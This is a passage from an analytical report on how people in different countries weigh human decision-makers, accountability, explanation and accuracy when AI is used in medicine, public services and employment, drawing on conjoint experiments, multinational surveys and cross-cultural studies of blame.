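But this ranking depends on including an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. The Danish experiment left that option out. If the American one had done the same, the largest possible improvement in the AI would have been from general practitioner level to better than a specialist. By subtraction, that improvement was worth about 13 points, less than having the clinician was worth, so the clinician would have ranked first instead of second.

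They also valued having a clinician present more than approval by any single institution. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a famous American hospital, were each worth 11.1 points. Certification by the local hospital was worth 7.8. However, the experiment specified only that a clinician was present, not that the clinician was responsible for the diagnosis, so some people may have wanted reassurance or a proper look at the rash.

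Every visit in the experiment cost the same, so nobody paid extra for a clinician. Bracic and colleagues point out that the burden of requiring one may fall on patients in places with few doctors, where AI could provide care that they do not get now. The 18-point preference for a clinician might be much smaller if seeing one meant a three-month wait.

### Visas, parking permits and police software

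People choosing systems for government offices did have to consider money. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run in December 2019 with 2,143 people in the United Kingdom. Everyone compared systems for deciding work visas. Half then compared systems for parking permits that depended on where the applicant lived, which left officials little discretion. The rest compared systems for permits that depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion. The table shows how much each change to a system raised or lowered the probability that people chose it, in percentage points.

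| Change | Work visa | Parking permit, little discretion | Parking permit, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Application has the highest cost, not £10 | −20 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The highest cost was £1,000 for a visa and £100 for a parking permit. Of the three figures for human involvement, only the 4 points for visas is statistically significant by the usual standard. Across the 19-point difference in accuracy, each extra point added roughly one percentage point of support, so people would have accepted software instead of a largely human visa decision if the software was right about four or five percentage points more often.

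Every system in the experiment included a human, so these answers don't show how much people would give up to have one at all. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, an administrator processed the application "with 100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm", which is more or less Peter Dunn's job. People were choosing how much of the decision an official like Dunn should make. Their answers suggest that once an official is handling the file, they will not give up much for that official to do more of the deciding.

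Losing the right to appeal lowered support at least twice as much as making the decision mostly human raised it. This fits the argument that people need a way to get mistakes corrected, although the experiment did not specify whether a person or a machine would hear the appeal.

Horvath and colleagues found little sign that people would tolerate a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy, if an official made most of the decision, though they had also expected this effect. The main exception was the parking permit with little discretion, where a largely human decision reduced people's dislike of the £100 price by about 7 points. That could easily be chance, given how many combinations they analysed.

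German researchers found a similar willingness to put results first. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception* reports two experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who compared algorithms that helped police predict burglaries or doctors predict skin cancer. None of the features they compared concerned a responsible human, but two of them, transparency and a say in the design for the people affected, could help others hold the algorithm's user to account.

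The researchers measured how much people valued these features in terms of the algorithm's true positive rate, the share of actual burglaries or cancers that it predicts. In the first experiment, letting the police see how the algorithm generally worked was worth as much to people as 4.5 percentage points of this rate. They valued a thorough test by independent experts no more than this, even though outside experts are much better placed to challenge the police. An algorithm that predicted 10% of burglaries, with no transparency and nobody consulted, was still more popular than no algorithm if it cost each household only €6 a year.

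The researchers conclude that people will trade away accountability for small gains in effectiveness, but it is debatable whether the gains are small. The police software started from a true positive rate of 5%, so an extra 4.5 points would almost double the number of burglaries it predicted. For skin-cancer software with a realistic rate of 85% to 95%, transparency was worth more than 6 points. People would have accepted a substantial loss, about six more missed cancers in every hundred, so that somebody besides the manufacturer could understand the software.

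### Whether a good explanation can replace a person

If people want a human partly for an explanation, they might need the human less when the software gives one. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother applying for a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's degree. Some learnt that a human had made the decisions, and others that the process was automated.

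The explanation varied too. Some participants saw only the result. Others also read that the decision followed the applicable regulations, or saw the general criteria. The remaining two groups saw how the criteria applied to the particular person. One group read what caused the decision, which in Kowal's case would be that the records showed two wage payments for one month. The other read what would have changed it, so in Kowal's case they would read that she would have received £180 more if the records had shown one payment.

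People generally thought the human decisions were fairer. Giving reasons specific to the individual case made both kinds of decision seem fairer, but it helped the automated ones more, and in some cases made them seem about as fair as the human ones. Reciting the general rules helped less.

People therefore seem to prefer a human partly because they want the decision explained. That is probably not the only reason, because the Danes could choose explainability separately and still gave about twice as much weight to a responsible physician. A fairness rating also covers only how the decision was made, so someone can find an automated refusal fair and still expect a person to answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.

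Having a human make the decision does not seem to reduce people's wish for an explanation. In one of seven studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), 170 Americans rated how important it was that AI be explainable in uses ranging from parole to sorting photographs. Their ratings were about the same whether the AI decided or only made a recommendation to a human. They would presumably not be satisfied with a doctor who relayed an AI's diagnosis but could not explain it.

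### Stakes, losses and what was on the list

People may insist on a human when the stakes are high, which would explain why the Danes demanded a responsible physician while the British were fairly relaxed about their administrators. A misdiagnosis can kill someone, while a mistake over a parking permit is mostly a nuisance.

It explains little else. The Germans weighed transparency against effectiveness in nearly the same way for burglary and for skin cancer. The British put almost as little value on human involvement in visas as in parking, although a visa can determine where somebody lives and works. (They were judging visas for other people, which may have made the stakes feel lower.)

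Nussberger and colleagues tested how stakes affect people's demand for explanations, though not for responsibility. They described the same AI, for instance one that allocates vaccines, with either serious or minor consequences. People rated an explanation as more important when the consequences were serious. But when they had to trade explanation against accuracy on a sliding scale, they leaned towards accuracy on average, and more so when the stakes were high. In the largest of these studies, with 1,344 Americans, the effect of stakes was in the same direction but tiny.

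Higher stakes can strengthen a preference and also make people more willing to give it up, because they raise the value of what people would get in exchange. The scale itself favoured accuracy, since the fully explainable AI at one end was "not at all accurate" and therefore of little use. Patients seem more willing to give up accuracy when the question is less extreme. Toh and colleagues cite *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a 43-country survey in which about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was less accurate.

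How much people will give up may depend more on whether they have lost something. In the Chinese experiments in *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, accountability mattered most when a decision left citizens worse off, and the AI's effectiveness mattered more when the result was good for them. Kowal might well choose the most accurate software if asked in advance what her agency should buy, but want somebody to answer for it after it has cost her £180 a month.

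If that is right, conjoint experiments underestimate how much a responsible human matters to the people who end up needing one, because participants choose a system before anything has gone wrong. But this timing cannot explain why the Danish, American and British results differ, because participants in all three studies chose in advance.

What people have just read can also change their preferences a lot. In the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, people felt less in control after reading about AI's benefits, and a paragraph about one risk made that feeling much stronger. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI, while 45% of those who read only about human officials wanted it to use more.

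The paragraph described one of three risks: that the state would come to depend on AI, that the AI's decisions would be hard to contest, or that nobody could see how it reached them. All three had about the same effect, which looks more like a general unease about handing power to machines. If people mainly missed having someone to answer to them, the difficulty of contesting decisions should have troubled them most. None of the descriptions included an official who could overturn the AI's decision, so the experiment cannot show whether one would have restored people's sense of control.

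The disagreement comes more from how the choices were designed than from stakes or outcomes. People gave a lot of weight to having a human involved when the alternative was a decision without one. This was true of the Danes, the Singaporeans, the Americans with a rash, and the American job seekers choosing between hiring systems. In Britain, where an official handled every application anyway, a larger human role was worth at most 4 points.

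Accuracy follows the same pattern. It mattered little in Denmark, where the worst machine was as good as a doctor, but a great deal in Britain, where the worst one got one in five decisions wrong. These studies also differ in country, year and type of decision, any of which could have affected the results. The American rash experiment is better evidence because the ranking changes within one group of people answering the same questions.

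Kowal's agency could therefore shape its claimants' answers by its choice of question. If it asked them to choose between a responsible officer and responsible software, they would probably insist on the officer, even if that made decisions considerably less accurate. If it asked whether Dunn should make a quarter or three quarters of each decision, they would probably care more about getting the right payment and being able to appeal than about his share. The agency still wouldn't know whether they wanted Dunn himself to be responsible or would be just as content with his manager or the agency as a whole, because none of these experiments compared those options.

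## What surveys across countries show about the human final say

Most of those experiments took place in a single country, and each had its own list of options, so they reveal little about whether people in some parts of the world insist on a human more than others do. Comparing regions requires putting the same question to people in many countries, which a handful of surveys have done since 2023. These surveys mostly concern the first of Anna Kowal's four wants, that a human decides. The clearest of them include a question about who should have the final say over a decision, but none includes one about whether a named person should answer for that decision afterwards.

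### Hospital patients on six continents

The most direct evidence comes from *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey known as COMFORT after the research network that ran it. Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries filled in a questionnaire in one of 26 languages. In one item, they chose the arrangement they would prefer for a diagnosis, supposing that an AI "has about the same accuracy as doctors". The table shows their answers as percentages.

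| Continent | Doctors alone | AI and doctors together, doctors decide | Together, equal authority | Together, AI decides | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6.9 | 76.9 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Asia | 6.0 | 66.9 | 17.0 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| North America | 5.2 | 73.9 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| South America | 9.1 | 72.0 | 12.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Africa | 7.1 | 68.9 | 15.8 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Australia | 5.1 | 79.9 | 9.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
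| All patients | 6.6 | 72.9 | 13.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

A doctor makes the final decision in both of the first two arrangements. In Asia, 73% of patients chose one of the two, compared with 76% in Africa, 79% in North America, 81% in South America, 84% in Europe and 85% in Australia. Few patients wanted to keep AI out of the diagnosis altogether. The share who would let the AI decide, with or without doctors involved, ranged from 5% in Europe to 10% in Asia.

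Equal authority is the hardest answer to interpret, because the question did not specify what would happen if the AI detected a tumour and the doctor did not. Some of the 17% of Asian patients who chose it may have expected a second doctor to resolve the disagreement, while others may simply have liked the idea of the doctor and the AI cooperating.

The assumption of equal accuracy makes the result more informative, since patients who cared only about avoiding mistakes would have no reason to insist on a doctor. About four in five still wanted a doctor to decide, so either they did not believe the assumption or they valued something about a doctor besides accuracy. It could have been the explanation or having somebody to complain to, but the question does not distinguish between these. It also did not include the patient as an option for the final say.

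Local staff handed out the forms and displayed them in places such as waiting rooms, so the patients were not a random sample. About half of the answers came from radiology departments, where people have usually just had imaging. The median age was 55 in Europe and 32 in Africa. More than half of the African patients had a university degree, compared with a fifth of the South Americans. The Australian percentages are based on 214 people.

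Patients at the same hospital also tended to answer alike. The researchers report an intraclass correlation of 0.22, meaning that roughly 22% of the variation in answers was between hospitals rather than between patients within them. They concluded that this ruled out meaningful comparisons between countries, and it weakens comparisons between continents too. With about 187 patients per hospital on average, the standard correction for this similarity divides the sample size by 1 + (187 − 1) × 0.22, or about 42, so the 13,806 patients provide about as much information as 330 people chosen independently.

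That correction is rough, since the hospitals differed in size and the 0.22 describes the survey in general rather than this question. If it is roughly right, the 11-point gap between Europe and Asia is about as large as its margin of error, even before accounting for who chose to respond. The margin of error does not put the overall majority of nearly 80% in doubt.

The survey is also dated. In 2023, 72% of the patients reported little or no knowledge of AI, and language models have improved greatly since then. According to the Technical University of Munich's *How patients view medical AI* (2025), the same network was running a follow-up with the same questionnaire in September 2025. The results, which do not seem to have been published yet, would be the best available test of whether patients still prefer a doctor's decision after experience with better AI.

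### Enthusiasm for AI and willingness to let it decide

The COMFORT data can be used to check whether the regions keenest on AI are also the most willing to let it decide, because the same patients answered questions about both. The table gives percentages, combining the two favourable answers to each of the first three questions.

| Continent | Positive about AI in medicine | Positive about AI as a second opinion for doctors | Would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision | Prefer an AI they can follow to a more accurate one they can't | Want a doctor to have the final say |
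|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 55 | 72 | 36 | 68 | 84 |
| Asia | 62 | 59 | 55 | 63 | 73 |
| North America | 63 | 76 | 45 | 80 | 79 |
| South America | 53 | 66 | 39 | 81 | 81 |
| Africa | 51 | 58 | 42 | 72 | 76 |
| Australia | 48 | 69 | 37 | 73 | 85 |
| Highest minus lowest | 15 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 12 |

Patients' enthusiasm for medical AI was a poor predictor of whether they wanted a doctor to decide. North American patients were the most positive about it, but 79% still wanted a doctor to make the decision. African patients were the second least positive and also the second least likely to insist on a doctor.

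European patients were 19 points less willing than Asian patients to trust an AI with a vital decision, but 13 points more favourable to AI as a second opinion. Greater suspicion of the technology therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. Europeans wanted AI to advise the doctor, while Asian patients were more open to giving it a larger role.

Even in Asia, where a majority of patients would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, nearly three quarters preferred a doctor to make the diagnosis. More than a fifth must have given both answers. The two answers are compatible, because people can be willing to accept an AI's decision and still prefer a doctor's when they can have one. A pollster who asks only about willingness will therefore find much less demand for a human than one who asks about preference.

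The fifth column covers something else Kowal wants, an explanation or at least an AI whose reasoning somebody can follow. North and South America led with about 80%, while Europe, which was near the top on the human final say, came second from bottom. A hospital chain might therefore find that its Brazilian and German patients are equally insistent on a doctor but differ over how much the doctor's software has to explain.

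The gap between regions in the table is smallest for the human final say, partly because shares near 80% have less room to vary than shares near 45%. Measured in odds, the differences are about the same size. The odds of wanting a doctor to decide were roughly twice as high in Australia as in Asia, and the odds of trusting an AI with a vital decision were roughly twice as high in Asia as in Europe. The wish for a human final say is therefore widespread, but not unusually uniform across regions.

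Patients' answers varied more with their health than with where they lived. Half of those in very good health would trust an AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health, who are the most likely to need such decisions made. Fewer than 200 of the patients surveyed were in very poor health.

### Newer surveys of patients and consumers

BCG, a management consultancy that advises health systems, surveyed 13,353 adults about AI and their health. EMARKETER's *Consumer Preference for Human-Only Care Over AI Increases for Higher-Stakes Medical Tasks* (2026) dates the fieldwork to November 2025 and lists the 15 countries, which include China, India, Brazil, Japan and the United States but none in Africa. All the respondents had internet access. For each of several tasks, people could choose help from a human, from AI, or from both. EMARKETER's *Consumers value AI for health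 info, but prefer human guidance* gives these percentages:

| Task | Human only | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and other administration | 32 | 46 |
| Summarising a visit to the doctor | 37 | 45 |
| General wellness guidance | 39 | 44 |
| Explaining test results | 46 | 41 |
| Information on the safety of medicines | 47 | 40 |
| Managing mental health | 53 | 34 |

AI alone attracted 12% for scheduling. As the tasks become more serious, people move from the combination towards a human alone.

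EMARKETER, a market-research publisher, and BCG describe the same survey quite differently. EMARKETER stresses that people turn to humans as the risks rise. BCG reports that most respondents would prefer AI alone, or a human with AI, to a human alone. That may be true on average, but it isn't true of mental health, where 53% wanted only a human. BCG also advises health-care managers not to be too cautious about AI, and it has a commercial reason to find that their patients are ready for it.

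The options offered, rather than a backlash against AI, probably explain most of the gap between the 7% of hospital patients who wanted doctors to diagnose alone in 2023 and the 46% of BCG's respondents who wanted only a human to explain their test results. The hospital patients could choose an arrangement in which AI helped and the doctor decided. BCG offered a combination without specifying who would be in charge, so people who wanted a doctor in charge could be sure of that only by choosing "human only". The hospital patients also assumed that the AI was as accurate as a doctor, and BCG's respondents may not have. BCG's question therefore measures whose help people want, which is related to, but different from, who they want to have the final say.

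Its published national figures measure the use of AI for health, not whether people want a human to have the final say. The news report *India Leads Global AI Health Adoption at 85%, Surpassing US and UK* puts that use at 85% in India, 50% in the United States, 43% in the United Kingdom and 34% in Japan. People who often ask a chatbot about their health may still want a doctor to decide whether they need an operation.

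A smaller study, *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (Lindinger, Schiermeier and colleagues, 2026), did ask about a particular operation: implanting a defibrillator, a device that can shock the heart back into rhythm. It surveyed 470 Europeans with serious heart disease, nearly all in Germany, the Netherlands or the United Kingdom. A defibrillator may save the patient's life, but it carries risks, and some patients later regret having it.

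Participants rated statements about the implant decision, such as "AI should make the decision", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other statements were about doctors basing their decision on AI, or on a statistical model that predicts a patient's risk. Average support for handing over the decision in these ways was 2.56 in the United Kingdom, 2.63 in Germany and 2.84 in the Netherlands, all below the neutral point of 3. These differences were not statistically significant, even though Germans were clearly more positive than the other two groups about the benefits of AI in medical decisions.

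Support for delegating depended far more on what the researchers called the system than on the patient's country. It averaged 3.13 when the statements referred to "personalised risk prediction" and 2.18 when they referred to AI, even though risk prediction may itself use AI. That difference of 0.95 is more than three times the largest difference between the countries. Participants had watched a short video about each technology, so they were reacting to more than a label, but a ministry could still get a more favourable poll result by asking about risk prediction instead of AI.

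These patients also agreed that they should take part in the decision themselves, with average scores between 4.32 and 4.58 in the three countries. COMFORT left out this kind of human final say. A doctor who overrode the AI without consulting the patient would not meet this expectation.

The study is weak evidence that Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom are alike. Lindinger and colleagues recruited through patient associations, self-help groups and Facebook, and only 86 participants were Dutch, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. The three countries are also rich neighbours, which makes them a poor starting point for finding out how much regions differ.

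### Accepting an AI in a human's place

Countries seem to differ much more when people judge an AI by itself. Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, analysed survey answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. Ithra, a Saudi cultural centre, ran the survey with the analytics consultancy PSB Insights in July and August 2023. People agreed or disagreed, with no neutral option, that they would use an AI in each of four roles. The percentages are the share of respondents in each country who agreed.

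| Role for the AI | Average of the 35 countries | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion that helps with day-to-day tasks | 75.7 | 50.8 | 89.2 |
| Adviser on a minor mental health problem | 60.6 | 33.0 | 85.9 |
| Teacher for one's child | 49.8 | 24.9 | 77.4 |
| Doctor who diagnoses | 45.3 | 25.6 | 71.3 |

About a quarter of people in one country and nearly three quarters in another agreed with the statement about medicine, "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor", a gap of 46 points. Part of the gap reflects differences between the countries' populations. People who trusted what they read online were much more willing to use an AI in all four roles, and men were more willing than women, by about 14 points for the doctor. After Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for these and several other personal characteristics, including anxiety, loneliness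 and optimism about life, willingness across the four roles still differed by nearly 30 points between the highest and lowest countries.

These statements measure whether people could do without a human, which is close to the opposite of the first of Kowal's four wants, and they don't cover the other three. The average of 45% for the AI doctor is about ten times the share of hospital patients who chose diagnosis by AI alone in the same year. One group was internet users and the other was people at a hospital, but the wording probably matters most. Yankouskaya and colleagues asked people whether they would let an AI diagnose them, without offering a doctor as an alternative. Someone who has to wait four months for an appointment could well agree and still choose the doctor if both were available that afternoon.

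Patients can also agree to a diagnosis by an AI and keep the final say. They can ignore the diagnosis or take it to a human doctor, and the statement did not rule this out. Letting an AI teach one's child comes closer to transferring authority, because the child has less chance to get a second opinion.

EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI, surveyed 18,152 people in 23 markets for *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026). For each of ten situations, people chose between an AI that acts for them, an AI that assists them while they keep control, and no AI. More people chose the assistant than the autonomous AI in all ten. Support for the autonomous AI was highest for redeeming discounts, where 36% chose it and 45% chose the assistant. For investment decisions, 14% chose the autonomous AI, 53% chose the assistant, and the remaining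 third wanted no AI.

EY itself emphasises the minority. The first chapter of its report argues that people are already letting AI decide, and that companies should prepare for the habit to spread. About 16% of respondents had used an AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months. EY also found that seven in ten consider human oversight essential, and that six in ten worry that organisations will fail to hold themselves accountable when their use of AI causes harm.

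Most of EY's situations concern the user's own final say. A shopper who lets an AI refill her basket gives up her own decision and can take it back next week. Kowal, by contrast, never had the decision about her benefit and cannot switch off the agency's software. A person might happily delegate their shopping but want an official to decide their benefit, so consumer surveys like this are weak evidence of what people expect of public offices.

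EY also sorts its markets into "pioneer", "transitional" and "lagging" groups. In the pioneer markets 24% of people had used autonomous AI, compared with 13% in transitional markets and 11% in lagging ones. This gap partly reflects how EY chose the pioneers, because the share of autonomous users was one of its three criteria, alongside overall use of AI and positive feelings about it. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that regions differ in their willingness to let AI act on its own. EY does not break down the choice between an assistant and an autonomous AI by market. EY's head of responsible AI, Sarah Liang, said of the demand for safeguards that she was surprised by "how consistent that expectation is across markets".

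### Hiring, managing and dismissing people

The most carefully sampled multinational survey is about employment. Eurobarometer, the European Union's polling programme, interviewed 26,415 people across all 27 member states in April and May 2024. In Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), 74% considered it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making in the workplace, 75% to require more transparency when employers use digital technology for decisions about staff, and 77% to involve workers in designing and adopting new technology.

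The first of those rules would require a human in every decision, and the second is closer to Kowal's wish for an explanation. Neither guarantees that the human does much. A manager who confirmed sixty dismissals in a morning, the way Peter Dunn confirms payments, might satisfy a ban on full automation. Respondents were also asked whether a rule would be important, and they could call several important without choosing between them.

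Eurobarometer respondents also rated particular uses of digital technology, including AI, as positive or negative, but the list did not include versions of these uses with a human in charge. Dismissing workers automatically was rated negatively by 78%, and selecting job applicants by 57%. Opinion was almost evenly split on allocating tasks and shifts, with 49% positive and 44% negative, while 67% were positive about improving workers' safety. Europeans seem to object most to using the technology to judge people and least to using it to protect them.

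The answers differ between countries. Across the EU, 16% viewed automatic dismissal positively, but Euronews (2025) reported 33% in Poland, 28% in Romania and 25% in Cyprus. About two thirds of Poles still did not favour the idea.

Attitudes to AI in general also differ widely between countries. Eurobarometer found that 86% of people in Denmark viewed robots and AI at work positively, compared with 48% in Greece and Portugal. But these figures measure optimism about the technology, and someone who welcomes it at work can still want a manager to make the decisions.

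The European Commission, which sponsored the survey, announced in *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) that a majority supports using robots and AI to make decisions at work. The nearest result in the full report is that 53% agreed such systems can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace, which is a belief about what the systems can do rather than support for using them. Since 74% also thought it important to ban fully automated decisions, many people must believe that AI can decide accurately and still not want it to decide alone. The hospital patients took a similar position when told to assume equal accuracy.

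### Benefits offices and courts

None of these cross-country surveys included a question about who should have the final say over a benefit payment, a visa or a prison sentence, so they don't cover Kowal's situation. The national experiments on such decisions can't fill the gap because they measured different things. British participants chose how much of a visa decision an official should make, while Chinese participants rated their trust in a welfare payment after learning who would answer for it. A difference between those results could come from the country, the decision or the question.

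Applying the medical figures to benefits decisions would be risky. Patients usually meet their doctor and can often look for another one, whereas a claimant has one benefits agency and may never meet the officer. People who have found officials unfair might be happier than patients to have a machine decide, or they might want a human even more because the state can force its decision on them. An international survey could settle this fairly cheaply by reusing the five options about diagnosis, with an official in place of the doctor.

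### How large the regional gaps are

In COMFORT, most patients on every continent surveyed wanted a doctor to have the final say. The majority was smallest in Asia, at 73%, and largest in Australia, where it was 12 points higher. Because of how the hospitals recruited their patients, the true difference could be somewhat larger or close to nothing.

A continent's average can hide large differences between its countries, and the hospital data cannot show them. Surveys with national results suggest that these differences are substantial, at least on related questions. Approval of automatic dismissal in Poland was 17 points above the EU average. Acceptance of an AI doctor differed by 46 points between the countries where it was highest and lowest.

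Countries therefore seem much further apart when people are asked whether they would make do with AI alone than when they can choose a doctor who uses it. Given that choice, most people on every continent surveyed want the doctor to decide. A health service or employer that operates in many countries can reasonably expect most people everywhere to prefer that a person makes the final decision, but it cannot assume that people in every country will be equally upset if nobody does.

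## Whether culture explains the differences between countries

Long before pollsters asked about AI, psychologists hypothesised that differences of this kind arise because cultures differ in what they regard as capable of acting. According to this hypothesis, people who attribute intentions and choices mainly to individuals respond to a harm by looking for the person who erred. People who also attribute them to groups and roles would blame the organisation and expect its leader to answer for it, even if the leader had no part in the error.

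Suppose the director of Anna Kowal's benefits agency retired just after the underpayment and a new director took over. If Kowal attributes actions mainly to individuals, she will want to hear from Peter Dunn or whoever wrote the faulty rule, and she will regard the new director as innocent. If she attributes them to the agency, she may expect the new director to apologise because he now represents it. She wants a person to answer in both cases, so the hypothesis is about which person people want to hear from. It gives no reason to expect that people in some countries would accept having no person answer.

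### Blaming a leader who did nothing

Morris, Menon and Ames (2001), in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, trace the difference to ideas that people absorb from stories, religious texts and institutions. One person might attribute a war to a leader's cunning, another to a nation's will or the wrath of God. Morris and his co-authors think American culture makes individuals the most familiar kind of actor, while Chinese culture emphasises families, groups and organisations more. People in both places can think of either kind of actor, but the kind their culture emphasises comes to mind more easily. This makes the theory believable but hard to refute, because a defender can always argue that a failed test did not bring the cultural idea to mind.

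Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) review the early evidence in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*. In 1999 Menon and others found that Japanese newspapers were more likely than American ones to trace corporate scandals to features of the company as a whole. Kashima and others later asked people how far individuals and groups can "intend", "decide" or "plan". North Americans and western Europeans rated individuals as more capable of this than groups, whereas Chinese, Korean and Japanese participants rated the two about equally.

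Hamilton and Sanders's research on everyday judgements of responsibility in the United States and Japan had drawn attention to social roles. A supervisor, for example, can be to blame for neglecting a duty even when a subordinate did the damage. Zemba and colleagues wanted to know whether people would also blame a leader who had done nothing wrong. A case in Japan suggested that they might. In 1996 the public learnt that the Health Ministry's negligence had let HIV contaminate blood products, causing hundreds of deaths. The minister apologised and accepted a 20% pay cut, despite having joined the ministry long after the harm.

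In their main comparison, 60 students in Japan and 56 at Stanford University in California read about a pupil who got food poisoning from a school lunch because the cook had forgotten to refrigerate the eggs. In one version, the principal retired after the incident and a new one arrived. Students rated whether each party was responsible, from 1 ("I don't think so") to 4 ("I think so"). These were the average ratings for that version:

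| Party | American students | Japanese students |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | 3.94 | 3.87 |
| School | 2.94 | 3.84 |
| Former principal | 2.32 | 3.13 |
| New principal | 1.29 | 2.16 |

Both groups blamed the cook almost as much as the scale allowed, but the Japanese students also blamed the school and both principals more than the other group did. Students who held the school more responsible tended to blame the new principal more too, especially if they thought the principal represented the school. This is consistent with blame passing from an organisation to whoever represents it. The effect was modest, though. The Japanese students' average rating for the new principal's responsibility was 2.16, close to the answer "not much".

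Another of the experiments makes it unlikely that they only meant a new principal should put the kitchen in order. In Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, 325 residents read about a speeding delivery driver who injured someone and whose manager retired just afterwards. Residents who held the new manager more responsible also tended to want an apology and a financial penalty from him. Once the researchers accounted for those two wishes, they found no link between holding him responsible and wanting him to improve training or monitoring.

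Zemba and colleagues also cite a study in which people who blamed an organisation more also blamed its innocent manager more, but only when it was difficult to punish the organisation directly. If that holds for AI, agency directors might face less pressure to resign in countries where agencies pay promptly for their software's errors.

In *Blaming*, the American law professor Mehra (2013) showed Americans and Japanese wordless cartoons of accidents and asked what the harm should be attributed to. They answered by marking images of people, machines, animals or conditions. The Americans more often marked a particular cause and, in some stories, a human action, while the Japanese more often chose the overall situation or no cause. This supports the claim that Americans look for an individual, but not the claim that Japanese people look for a leader, because someone who blames the situation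 may not expect anybody to answer for it.

Leaders also answer for things they did not personally do in countries where people supposedly think of individuals first. Westminster ministers do this, and Mark Rutte's cabinet did it over the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Political custom can evidently lead people to expect this of leaders, whether they think first of individuals or of groups.

### Blame, credit and cooperation with machines

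Experiments on AI have tested the hypothesis only indirectly, because no cross-cultural experiment has let people blame an organisation's leader. The Chinese welfare experiment offered staff, developers and the AI as account givers, but it also left out the head of the Bureau.

*Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) compared Japanese students with American online workers. Participants read about a runaway train that would kill four coal miners. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could save them by opening a chute, but this would kill another worker. When the repairer opened the chute, participants blamed the human and the robot about equally, with average scores of 41 for the human and 42 for the robot. When the repairer did nothing, they blamed the robot more, with averages of 24 for the robot and 14 for the human. This pattern did not differ significantly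 between the two countries.

Other results differed between the two countries. Japanese participants gave less blame overall, averaging 27 compared with 37 among Americans. Fewer Japanese participants rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement (19% compared with 25%). They were also more willing to let a robot open the chute (51%) than a human (40%), while Americans made no such distinction.

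The similarity in blame is limited evidence because, before comparing blame, the researchers excluded everyone who had rejected the robot as a target. This group included people who blamed the robot's designers instead, and they came closest to asking for a human to answer. The experiment therefore shows that Japanese and American people who are willing to blame a robot do so in a similar way, but it does not show whom the others would hold responsible.

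A second experiment is closer to office work. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, told 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post without AI, or got it from a standard language model or one personalised with Robin's earlier writing. The post was either useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

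Using AI did not significantly reduce how much participants blamed Robin in Britain, the United States or China. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more when Robin used AI than when Robin did not, while the difference was not significant among American and Chinese participants. A programming error made this comparison unusable in Singapore.

Credit also varied between countries. Participants in Britain, the United States and Singapore gave Robin 14 to 18 points more credit with a personalised model than with a standard one. In China the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant. Chinese participants blamed Robin about 5 points more for harm done with a personalised model, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

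These results do not divide neatly into East and West. Singapore resembled Britain and the United States on credit, and Britain was the exception on blame, though that exception is uncertain. Blame for using a standard model rose by 11 points in Britain and 5 points in the United States. Only the British increase was statistically significant, but that does not prove that the countries differ. Earp and colleagues also had not planned the comparison between countries.

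Like Robin, Dunn approved something he barely read. The experiment suggests that blaming the software would do little to protect him in any of the three countries, although Robin chose to use AI and Dunn did not.

The clearest national difference in whom people hold responsible is between India and countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) describes an experiment with 302 people in India and 351 in OECD countries. In simulated missions, participants tried to save lives or limit casualties, with 30 seconds for each decision and advice from an AI or a human expert. Both groups accepted a lot of responsibility themselves, and within each group, participants relied on AI and human advice about equally. But Indian participants also held the AI, its programmer and its producer highly responsible, which OECD participants were reluctant to do.

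Agrawal suggests that the Indian participants may have thought of the AI as part of a group that shared responsibility. That would fit part of the cultural hypothesis, but they spread responsibility over more parties rather than passing it up to a leader. The two groups also came from different websites for paid online tasks, so some of the gap may reflect who uses each site.

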